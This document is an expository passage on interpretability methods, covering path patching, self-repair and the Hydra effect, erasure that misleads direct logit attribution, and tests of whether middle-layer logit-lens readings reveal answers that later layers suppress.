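Path patching is a variant of patching that separates the routes by which a component acts. The researcher changes what one component passes to another, or to the output, and leaves its other connections alone. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used path patching on GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A valid continuation is a two-digit number above 32. They measured the total probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones, which averaged 81.7% in the intact model.

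To disrupt a component, they gave it the input from a matching prompt with a start year ending in 01. They compared the loss of performance when the disruption reached only the output with the loss when it reached only later components. With GPT-2 Small's layers numbered from 0 to 11, the results for the late feed-forward networks were:

| Feed-forward network | Loss through the direct path | Loss through later components |
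|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 14% | 39% |
| Layer 9 | 28% | 32% |
| Layer 10 | 56% | 16% |

Layer 8 has a modest direct effect but a large indirect effect through later layers. Layer 11 is the last layer, so its feed-forward network can only affect the output directly. A layer's direct and indirect losses needn't add up to its total effect, because the measure uses probabilities.

A component's direct effect can be misleading on its own. In the same study, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the attention heads' outputs by the unembedding matrix and found that the start year scored highest. Predicting that year would be a mistake, since the end year has to be later. The researchers conclude that the heads pass the start year to the feed-forward networks, which then give higher scores to the years above it.

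### A check on component readings

Multiplying a component's output by the unembedding matrix skips the final normalisation, so Hanna and colleagues checked whether this distorted their results. They multiplied the output of each of the ten most important neurons in layer 10's feed-forward network by the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does with a hidden state. They then measured the same neurons' direct effects by path patching, which includes the normalisation, and compared the two sets of results for every combination of start year and candidate end year.

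The patterns were essentially the same except in magnitude, both for the three most important neurons separately and for all ten together. No single neuron computed "greater than", but the sum of the ten approximated it.

The agreement supports using such readings to find which tokens a component directly favours. The formula for direct effects also predicts this agreement. If the normalisation scale barely changes, the measured effect is the difference between two readings, divided by a constant. The check therefore mainly shows that normalisation and the comparison with the 01 prompts left the pattern intact. It can't show that the readings capture a component's whole role, because path patching along the direct route excludes its indirect effects by design.

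### The Hydra effect

If a component has a large direct effect, removing it should have at least as large a total effect, since this should also harm the later components that rely on it. McGrath and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each attention and feed-forward layer, they measured the direct effect on the logit of the model's top token, after subtracting the average logit across the vocabulary. They then measured the total effect of replacing the layer's output with its output from each of 15 other prompts, one at a time.

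For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. In one example, removing the output of attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to raise the same token's logit more. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less once the attention layer that raised it was removed.

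The compensation was strongest in the middle and later-middle layers. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit to the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' compensation. In the middle layers, the two kinds of response together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing an attention layer that contributes 1 to the final logit might therefore lower that logit by only 0.3.

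The indirect-object study had already found backup heads that take over when the usual name-copying heads fail. Its researchers suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues saw the effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

A component can have a large direct effect but zero total effect in two simple ways. Suppose it writes $x$ and a later component writes $f$, so the output is $x + f$. In erasure, $f = -x$, so the output is zero with or without the first component. In self-repair, $f$ is zero while the first component works and $x$ when the first component fails, so the output is always $x$. The first component's attribution is $x$ in both cases, although it produces the answer only in self-repair, where the later component can replace it.

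### Self-repair after removing single heads

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several models, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, and used general training text. They ran the Pythia and two smaller GPT-2 models on a million tokens and replaced one head's output at a time with its output from unrelated text. Their measure compares the change in the correct next token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect:

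$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit, and the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is removed, the self-repair is 0.3. In every model tested, many heads in the later layers had some self-repair on average, measured on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect.

The response varies widely between tokens, which the averages don't show. For the same head, it might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the whole loss on another. A fixed correction, such as multiplying every measured effect by three, would therefore not recover the direct effects.

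Part of the compensation comes from the final normalisation, which involves no later head or neuron. Removing a head tends to shrink the last hidden state, and dividing by a smaller scale enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda derive the change for a head with nothing after it but the final normalisation. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after the removal,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

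Subtracting $\Delta\text{DE}$ from both sides leaves the self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\right)$$

The second bracket is the logit that would remain if the scale stayed fixed. When it is large, even a small change of scale can noticeably affect the result. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10.5. Removing it would leave 10 at a fixed scale, but if the removal makes the scale ratio 1.02, the logit becomes 10.2, so normalisation restores 0.2 of the lost 0.5.

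For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalisation scale fell on 91% of the tested tokens when the researchers replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on every token when they replaced it with zeros. For another head, in the same model's last layer, replacing the output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing to it. Only normalisation could have caused this, because no component comes after the head.

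Across many layers and models, normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication. They calculated the share for each token and limited it to between 0 and 100% before averaging. This removes very large values, but it also counts as zero any case where normalisation made the loss worse. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which would be a smaller amount whenever self-repair is incomplete.

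The same formula applies to a logit gap, with the remaining gap in place of the remaining logit. Gaps are often smaller than the logits themselves, so normalisation usually restores less of a gap than of a logit. In the normalised toy model, layer 2's write contributes 0.63 to the Paris logit by attribution. Removing that write while layer 3 still adds $(3, 0)$ lowers the Paris logit by only 0.26, but it also raises the Rome logit by 0.37, so the gap between them falls by 0.63.

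The remaining self-repair came from later heads and neurons. In Llama-7B, for example, Rushing and Nanda removed a head in a late layer and examined the 11,008 neurons in the last layer. On more than 40% of the tested tokens, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. Many such neurons had been counteracting the head's contribution and stopped when the head was removed. The neurons that compensated varied between prompts. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest self-repairing neurons on more than 16% of tokens.

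It is unclear why models have self-repair, since no heads are removed in normal use. Rushing and Nanda suggest that it may happen because layers refine a running prediction, so a later head would make a correction that an earlier head had not made. As this idea predicts, they found some heads that write less when the residual stream already contains extra copies of their own output. Other heads don't fit the idea, and the normalisation result shows that some repair is a side effect of putting the model into a state it would never reach by itself.

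Self-repair is less of a problem for finding which components matter than for measuring how much they matter. A few components usually have far larger effects than the rest, so they stand out even when self-repair removes most of their measured effect. But researchers may wrongly include or leave out components near the threshold.

### Contributions that later layers erase

Attribution can also assign a large contribution to a head whose output never reaches the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a head in a small transformer with four layers, numbered 0 to 3. To follow the head's output $b$ through the model, they calculated how much of it the residual stream $a$ contained at each later point:

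$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

The ratio was about 1 after the head wrote its output in layer 0, and stayed there until the end of layer 1. It fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically cancelled 90.7% of the layer 0 head's output.

To test whether the six heads were responding to the first head, the researchers subtracted the first head's output from the information the six heads copy. With that change, 0.91 of the first head's output remained after layer 2. The six heads were therefore reading that output and removing it, which confirms the kind of deletion that Elhage and colleagues had suspected.

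The erasure also appeared in the attributions. Janiak and colleagues calculated contributions to the logit gap between the model's top two tokens at every position in 30 texts. The first head's contribution had a correlation of −0.70 with the part of the erasing heads' contribution that responded to it. For every unit attributed to the first head, the erasing heads contributed about −0.61 on average.

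The researchers then wrote four prompts on which attribution would overstate the head's role. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completed with "bottom". According to attribution, the head strongly favoured "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, its attribution stayed about the same, so it couldn't have been using the cupboard sentence to choose the word. Other heads with high attributions on these prompts lost much of that attribution in the same test.

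Janiak and colleagues conclude that the head doesn't directly contribute to these predictions. The replacement test alone doesn't establish this, because a head that adds the same vector to every text still shifts the logits by a constant amount, as layer 3 of the original toy model does. The conclusion also depends on the erasure result, which shows that most of that shift disappears later. The attribution is still arithmetically correct, since its positive and negative terms add up to the real gap, but it is a mistake to interpret one term without the others that cancel it.

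They recommend averaging attributions over prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant push towards one token cancels out. They also recommend using activation patching to measure indirect effects. Their result shows that erasure can make attribution misleading, but they studied only one head in one small model, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

### Including indirect effects at lower cost

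The models in these experiments, from a four-layer transformer to Chinchilla 7B and Llama-7B, are small and old by the standards of 2026. Patching every component also takes a lot of compute in larger models, because each component needs its own run. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) estimates both direct and indirect effects with a single forward and backward pass.

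Their method starts with the token direction $w_a$ at the end of the model and works backwards. At each layer, it asks which earlier direction would have led to the current one, either by staying in the stream or by passing through that layer. Writing $g_\ell$ for the part that passes through the layer,

$$t^{(L)} = w_a, \qquad t^{(\ell-1)} = t^{(\ell)} + g_\ell\!\left(t^{(\ell)}\right)$$

A component's score is the dot product of its output with the direction $t$ at the point where the component writes. Without the $g_\ell$ terms, $t$ would be $w_a$ everywhere, and the score would be ordinary direct attribution apart from the normalisation scale. The $g_\ell$ terms add the effect that a component's output has through later layers. To calculate them, the method replaces each layer with a linear approximation based on the current prompt.

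Jantsch and colleagues compared the scores with activation patching on 200 indirect-object prompts, using all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods had 14 of their top 20 heads in common. The rank correlation across all the heads was only 0.39, which the researchers attribute to about 900 heads whose effects were too small to rank reliably. Among the heads with a real effect, the rank correlation was 0.905, and the two methods always agreed on whether a head helped or hurt. On long question-answering prompts, the new method took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371.

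A second test ranked heads and neurons by score, then measured the answer's probability after removing the highest-ranked ones and after keeping only those. On factual prompts, the method had a combined score of 123.5, compared with 92.8 for the next-best method. Scores can exceed 100 because keeping only the helpful components removes those that lower the answer's probability. On the indirect-object task, the method scored 86.9, below the 92.9 achieved by simply ranking attention heads by the size of their activations.

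The method follows a single token's logit, so it misses heads that help by lowering a rival's logit. Starting from $w_a - w_b$ instead of $w_a$ would include such a head's effect on one chosen rival. The linear approximation can also fail when components have a strong effect only in combination. The comparison with patching extends this kind of attribution to a more recent model, but that model is about the same size as Chinchilla 7B, and the comparison covers only one task, which researchers already understood well.

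## When a middle layer and the final logits favour different tokens

Suppose a lens ranks token $A$ first at a middle layer and the model outputs $B$. Researchers often describe this as the model knowing one answer and giving another, but there are three possible explanations:

- The state favoured $A$, and later layers reversed that prediction.
- The lens misread the state, which didn't favour $A$ in any form that later layers could use.
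- The state contained $A$ as information for working out the answer, and $A$ was never a candidate for the next token.

Each explanation predicts different results from a second lens, a control and an intervention. The control repeats the reading in a case where $A$ shouldn't appear, such as on an unrelated prompt.

| Explanation | Second lens | Control | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers reversed the prediction | Usually finds $A$ too | $A$ scores high only on prompts that call for it | Disabling the components that act against $A$ makes the model output $A$ more often |
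| The lens misread the state | Often finds another token | $A$ also scores high on unrelated prompts | Removing $A$'s direction has no more effect than removing a random one |
| $A$ was never a candidate | Usually finds $A$ too | $A$ scores high only on prompts that involve it | Replacing $A$ with a related concept changes $B$ to the answer that fits the new concept |

The second lens has to rest on different assumptions from the first. A tuned lens is a poor test for a reversed prediction, because it is trained to match the model's final output and may have learned to predict the reversal. The intervention also has to be selective, because deleting all the later layers would make the model output whatever the logit lens shows, and so would "recover" $A$ under any of the three explanations.

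A fall in $A$'s probability doesn't show that anything lowered $A$'s logit. In the toy model, the logit lens gives Rome a probability of 58% after layer 2, and the final output gives it 12%, but Rome's logit is 2 at both points. Rome's probability fell because layer 3 raised the logit for Paris above Rome's and changed no other logit.

### Counting letters

Datta and colleagues tested six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and their instruction-tuned versions, on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were split evenly between 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score 33%, and the base models scored close to that. The Qwen and Gemma base models answered 1 to almost every prompt, while the Llama base models spread their answers evenly. After instruction tuning, the models mostly alternated between 1 and 2 and scored about 40%.

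Linear probes did much better. For each letter and layer, the researchers trained a probe to predict how often the letter occurred, then tested it on new words. Accuracy was above 90% in early layers for single tokens and above 80% in most layers at the last token of the word, but it stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Datta and colleagues conclude that models often compute the correct count internally but fail to output it.

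The probe results don't establish this, because a linear probe calculates a weighted sum and so can do the counting itself. Suppose a hidden state had one coordinate for each position in a word, equal to 1 if the letter there is "p" and 0 otherwise. For "apple", these coordinates would be $(0, 1, 1, 0, 0)$. A probe that gives each of them a weight of 1 would get the right count, 2, even though no part of the model had added them up.

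The researchers decided against a control task, in which a probe learns random labels to show how much it can memorise. They argue that their probes couldn't have memorised the answers, since no test word appeared in training. This rules out memorising whole words, but different words can share tokens. If many words end in the token "ness", for example, a probe at the last token could learn that words with this ending contain at least two "s"s. The single-token test avoids this problem because its test tokens didn't appear in training either.

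A more useful control would be to probe for the count of a letter that the prompt doesn't ask about. If the probe predicted that count equally well, the state would contain the word's spelling rather than an answer to the question.

Datta and colleagues used the logit lens on about 100 prompts that a model had answered wrongly, to find where the correct count was lost. They tracked the probability gap between the model's answer and the correct one from layer to layer. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last feed-forward network, 9 in the last layer's attention heads and 8 in its feed-forward network. In Llama 3.2 3B, almost all of the late growth, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward network. The researchers interpret the growth as suppression of the correct answer.

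But the gap also grows when the wrong answer gains and the correct one loses nothing. Since the researchers chose only prompts that the model got wrong, the gap had to be positive by the last layer. If early layers give every digit a probability near zero, the gap has to appear in some later layer. A late push towards "1" on every prompt would produce this pattern in Qwen even if there were no correct count to suppress. Comparing the logits for "1" and "2" on prompts whose correct answer is 1 would help test this explanation. If the late layers favour "1" just as strongly on those prompts, they are adding a default answer.

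Activation patching gave some further evidence of suppression. One attention head in Qwen2.5-3B, which the researchers place in the final layer, reduced the restored logit gap by 10% to 15%. However, they kept only prompt pairs where the model favoured the correct digit over the average of its rivals on the clean prompt. The patching result therefore covers different cases from the wrong answers they studied with the lens.

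The most direct test would be to disable the suspected components on the prompts that the model gets wrong and see whether accuracy rises. Without that test, the evidence supports only the narrower claims that the states contain information about spelling and that late layers push towards a default answer.

### Instructions not to say a word

Sometimes the user wants the prediction to reverse. *Semantic Gravity Wells* gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions, each with an expected one-word answer, and told it not to use that word. The more probable the word was without the instruction, the more often the model used it anyway. It used the word in 5% of sampled answers when that probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8.

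The most revealing comparison is within this high-probability group, divided by whether the model's most probable answer broke the instruction:

| High-probability group | Instruction followed | Instruction broken |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 465 | 438 |
| Final probability of the word, no instruction | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Final probability of the word, with instruction | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Last feed-forward network's contribution to the word's logit | +9.7 | +12.4 |
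| Last attention layer's contribution to the word's logit | −1.2 | −0.8 |

The contributions are direct logit attributions computed with the instruction present. When the model followed the instruction, the word's logit lens probability stayed near zero through layer 21, peaked around layer 25 and then fell. When the model broke the instruction, the probability kept rising.

Even in the successful cases, the last layer's two parts together added about 8.5 to the forbidden word's logit, compared with about 11.6 in the failures. The word must therefore have lost probability in the successful cases because other tokens gained more, or because the final normalisation changed the balance between them. The attribution can't show which, because it follows only the forbidden word. Attributing the logit gap between that word and the one the model used instead would distinguish the two explanations.

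An intervention gives better evidence of a late reversal. On 250 prompts, half of them failures, the researcher replaced the hidden state at the answer position with the one from a run without the instruction. On prompts where the model had followed the instruction, the forbidden word's probability rose by:

| Replaced state | Average rise |
|---|---|
| After any of layers 0 to 17 | Less than 0.01 |
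| After layer 24 or 25 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| After layer 26 | 0.24 |
| After layer 27 | 0.38 |

Layer 27 is the last layer, so replacing its output gives the prediction without the instruction. The 0.38 is therefore the instruction's full average effect in these cases, not separate evidence that layer 27 matters. The earlier rows are more informative: after the replacement at layer 25, the state at the answer position no longer reflected the instruction, yet the word regained at most 0.07. The last two layers must have restored most of the instruction's effect using information from other positions, which supports a real reversal in the final layers.

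For failures, the same replacement lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, so the instruction had made the forbidden word more likely. But the 250 prompts included failures from across the range of starting probabilities, whereas 438 of all 624 failures were in the high-probability group. In that group, the instruction lowered the word's probability by 0.19 on average, which wasn't enough to prevent the failures. Overall, the instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

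The study also shows why failures should be compared with successes. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern alone doesn't explain the failures.

### English in the middle layers

The English words that Wendler and colleagues found in the middle layers during French-to-Chinese translation could fit any of the three explanations. A reversed prediction seems the least likely if the examples in the prompt make the answer's language clear. It is harder to tell whether the lens is biased towards English or the state represents the word's meaning in a form close to English.

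*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compares models with different training data. Aya-23-8B was trained on a balanced mix of languages, Llama 3.1 8B was trained mainly on English, and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B is a Llama model with extensive further training on Chinese. Each prompt gave five examples of translated words and then a new word to translate. At each layer, the researchers added up the logit-lens probabilities of the correct word and its synonyms in each of 13 languages.

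When translating from English to Chinese, the models gave these readings:

- In Llama, English led in most layers, and Chinese appeared only in the last few.
- In Chinese-LLaMA, Chinese led in most layers.
- In Aya, several languages appeared between layers 20 and 27, including Japanese, but English was still the strongest.

Across 54 translation tasks, the researchers count eight of the 13 languages as having significantly different readings in Aya and Llama, but they name only seven. They suggest that Aya uses relationships between languages instead of relying on English alone. A simpler explanation for the Japanese words may be that Japanese and Chinese, though from different language families, share many written characters, so a state that favours a Chinese word may also favour a similar Japanese one.

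An English-to-Chinese prompt is also a weak test of whether a model translates through English, because the English word is already in the prompt and the lens might be picking that up. A French-to-Chinese prompt doesn't have this problem.

The choice of lens also adds uncertainty. Trinley and colleagues skip the normalisation step, so some of the differences between layers and models may come from the length of the hidden-state vectors. *The Latin Substrate*, the 2026 study of script choice, was more cautious and read only the last ten layers.

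Comparing the three models shows that the language in the middle layers depends on training, but both remaining explanations predict this. Training mostly on English could bias the unembedding matrix towards English tokens, or it could lead the model to represent meanings in a form close to English. Replacing the English word in the middle layers with another can distinguish these explanations. If the Chinese output changes to match, the model was using what the lens found. Neel Nanda's team made similar swaps work on translation prompts in Qwen 3.6 27B, using the Jacobian lens. This is evidence against a simple misreading in that model, but it doesn't validate logit lens readings of Aya or Llama.

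### Questions about images

Models that answer questions about images allow a broader test of whether middle-layer preferences are related to correctness. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* studied three such models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Its main test uses yes-or-no questions about whether a particular object is in a picture. At each layer, the researchers calculated how far the correct token scored above or below its strongest competitor.

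Each possible sign of a correct answer was scored by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher on that sign than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Layerwise signed margin | 0.722 | 0.701 | 0.634 |
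| Linear probe at the best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

Comparing the signed margin with the model's confidence is unfair because calculating the margin requires the correct answer. The margin appears to do better, but nobody could use it to check a model's answer to a new question. At the last layer, the margin is positive exactly when the model's top token is correct, so it should separate right from wrong answers perfectly. The lower scores in the table must therefore come from earlier layers or from a looser way of matching tokens to answers. They show that a middle-layer preference for the correct answer is related to a correct output, which is unsurprising because each layer builds on the one before.

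The probe doesn't need the correct answer once it is trained, so its scores are more useful, but they come from a small test. The researchers held back 200 of the 1,000 questions. Qwen2-VL answers 87.4% of such questions correctly, so the probe's score of 0.971 for that model depends on roughly 25 wrong answers.

Another experiment tested whether the models use what the probe finds. Switching off the ten neurons that the probe relied on most did not change Qwen2-VL's accuracy and reduced PaliGemma's by only 0.7 percentage points. In LLaVA, switching off five such neurons reduced accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%, while switching off five random ones had no effect. But that drop was a difference of only four answers on a 200-question test.

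When asked whether a dog in a picture was wearing a collar, PaliGemma wrongly answered "No". In the logit lens, "Yes" rose through the first ten layers, but at layer 14 of 18 the logit for "No" was 9.57 higher. This looks like a clear case of suppression, but that lead corresponds to odds of about 14,000 to 1, and the model's final probability for "No" was only 54.6%. If the lens was accurate at layer 14, the last layers moved the prediction strongly away from the wrong answer. Alternatively, the lens may have exaggerated the lead.

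### Using earlier layers to correct answers

If later layers sometimes discard a correct answer, a program might recover it from an earlier layer. DoLa, an early method of this kind, contrasts the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer. A fixed rule like this can also make answers worse. *TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) cites a test in which DoLa lowered Mistral-7B's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 53.8 to 42.9.

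TRACE chooses its correction according to how the scores change across layers. It works only on multiple-choice questions. For each candidate answer $i$, made up of the tokens $v_{i,1}, \dots, v_{i,m_i}$, it uses the logit lens to calculate an average log-probability at every layer:

$$s_{\ell,i} = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{r=1}^{m_i} \log p^{(\ell)}(v_{i,r})$$

It then measures whether the candidates' relative scores vary along one pattern or several. Subtract the average candidate score at each layer, collect the results for the second half of the network in a matrix $X$, and let $\lambda_j$ be the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$. The effective dimension is

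$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

A value of 1 means that the layers differ only in how strongly they express a single preference, and in which direction. With two candidates the value is always 1. TRACE then does one of three things:

- If the dimension is above 1.0015, it finds the layer with the clearest preference, measured by the margin between the top two candidates relative to the entropy. It uses that layer's ranking only if the final layer is uncertain and a middle layer's margin is much larger than the final one.
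- If the dimension is lower, nine of the 15 models use a combination of the final scores $b$ and a summary of several layers, $t$.
- The other six models fall back on the scores at layer 0 when the final layer's best candidate has an average log-probability below −1.

A ratio calculated from each model's weights determines which of the last two rules applies.

Ranade tested TRACE on 15 models and three sets of questions, with the same settings throughout. Accuracy improved in all 45 combinations, by an average of 12.3 percentage points. The averages over the 15 models were:

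| Test | Candidates | Model alone | With TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Usually several | 29.8% | 36.5% |
| HaluEval-QA | 2 | 65.5% | 78.5% |
| HaluEval-Sum | 2 | 36.7% | 53.7% |

These results compare TRACE only with the uncorrected model. On HaluEval-Sum, which tests a choice between two candidate summaries, 13 of the 15 uncorrected models scored below 50%, worse than guessing. Always choosing the candidate that the uncorrected model ranked second would average 63.3%, almost ten points better than TRACE. A large gain on this test is therefore weak evidence that TRACE found a correct answer in the earlier layers.

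The combination rule can even overturn an answer that the earlier layers support. The corrected scores are

$$u = (1-\lambda)\, b + \lambda\, t$$

TRACE keeps the model's answer unless the summary scores $t$ have a larger margin than the final scores $b$. In that case, it sets $\lambda$ to 1 if $t$ gives the model's preferred candidate a higher score than $b$ does, and to −1 otherwise. With $\lambda = -1$, the corrected scores are $2b - t$. Suppose the final scores for two candidates are −1.0 and −1.2, and the summary scores are −1.5 and −3.0. Both favour the first candidate, but the corrected scores are −0.5 and +0.6, so TRACE chooses the second. With two candidates, this setting can change the answer only when the summary favours the same candidate as the model, by more than twice the model's gap. Switching the answer this way may help on tests where the model is usually wrong, but it doesn't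 recover a suppressed answer.

The fallback rule has a different problem because it can rely on layer 0, the embedding, where no attention head has yet moved information between positions. Layer 0's score for each token depends only on the token just before it, so the ranking ignores almost everything in the question. TRACE excludes this layer from its other calculations because it reflects the input token. Yet for the six models that use the fallback, every change on the two HaluEval tests comes from layer 0 scores. Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy on HaluEval-Sum rose from 26% to 56% this way. Layer 0 can't compare a summary with the text it describes, so the gain must come from the wording of the candidates.

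TruthfulQA gives better evidence that middle layers can help. Nearly all its questions have an effective dimension above the threshold, so the single-layer rule applies. On average, the rule replaced the model's answer on about 37% of the questions and kept it on most of the rest. When Ranade turned off the other two rules, the average gain over all 45 combinations was 2.1 points. All of that gain came from TruthfulQA, where it averaged about 6.3 points, because the single-layer rule never applies to the HaluEval tests.

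One TruthfulQA question asks what personality people born in the Year of the Snake have. The correct candidate answer is that zodiac signs aren't correlated with personality, but all 15 models preferred a stereotype such as "cunning". TRACE corrected the answers of 12 models, left those of two Gemma models unchanged, and replaced a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answer with another wrong one. The layer it chose for the successful corrections ranged from 3 to 31.

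A correct answer at layer 3 may reflect the candidate's wording rather than an early rejection of astrology. The correct candidate is a full sentence, while its rivals are mostly single words or short phrases. Averaging over tokens may favour the sentence, because words such as "with" after "correlated" are easy to predict. Scoring the same candidates without the question would be a simple control. If the correct one still scored highest in the early layers, those layers would be responding to its wording.

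Even where the correction works, it takes longer than ordinary scoring. TRACE took 2.27 times as long on average, mainly because it applies the unembedding matrix at many layers. It also needs a list of candidate answers, which isn't available when a model generates open-ended text.
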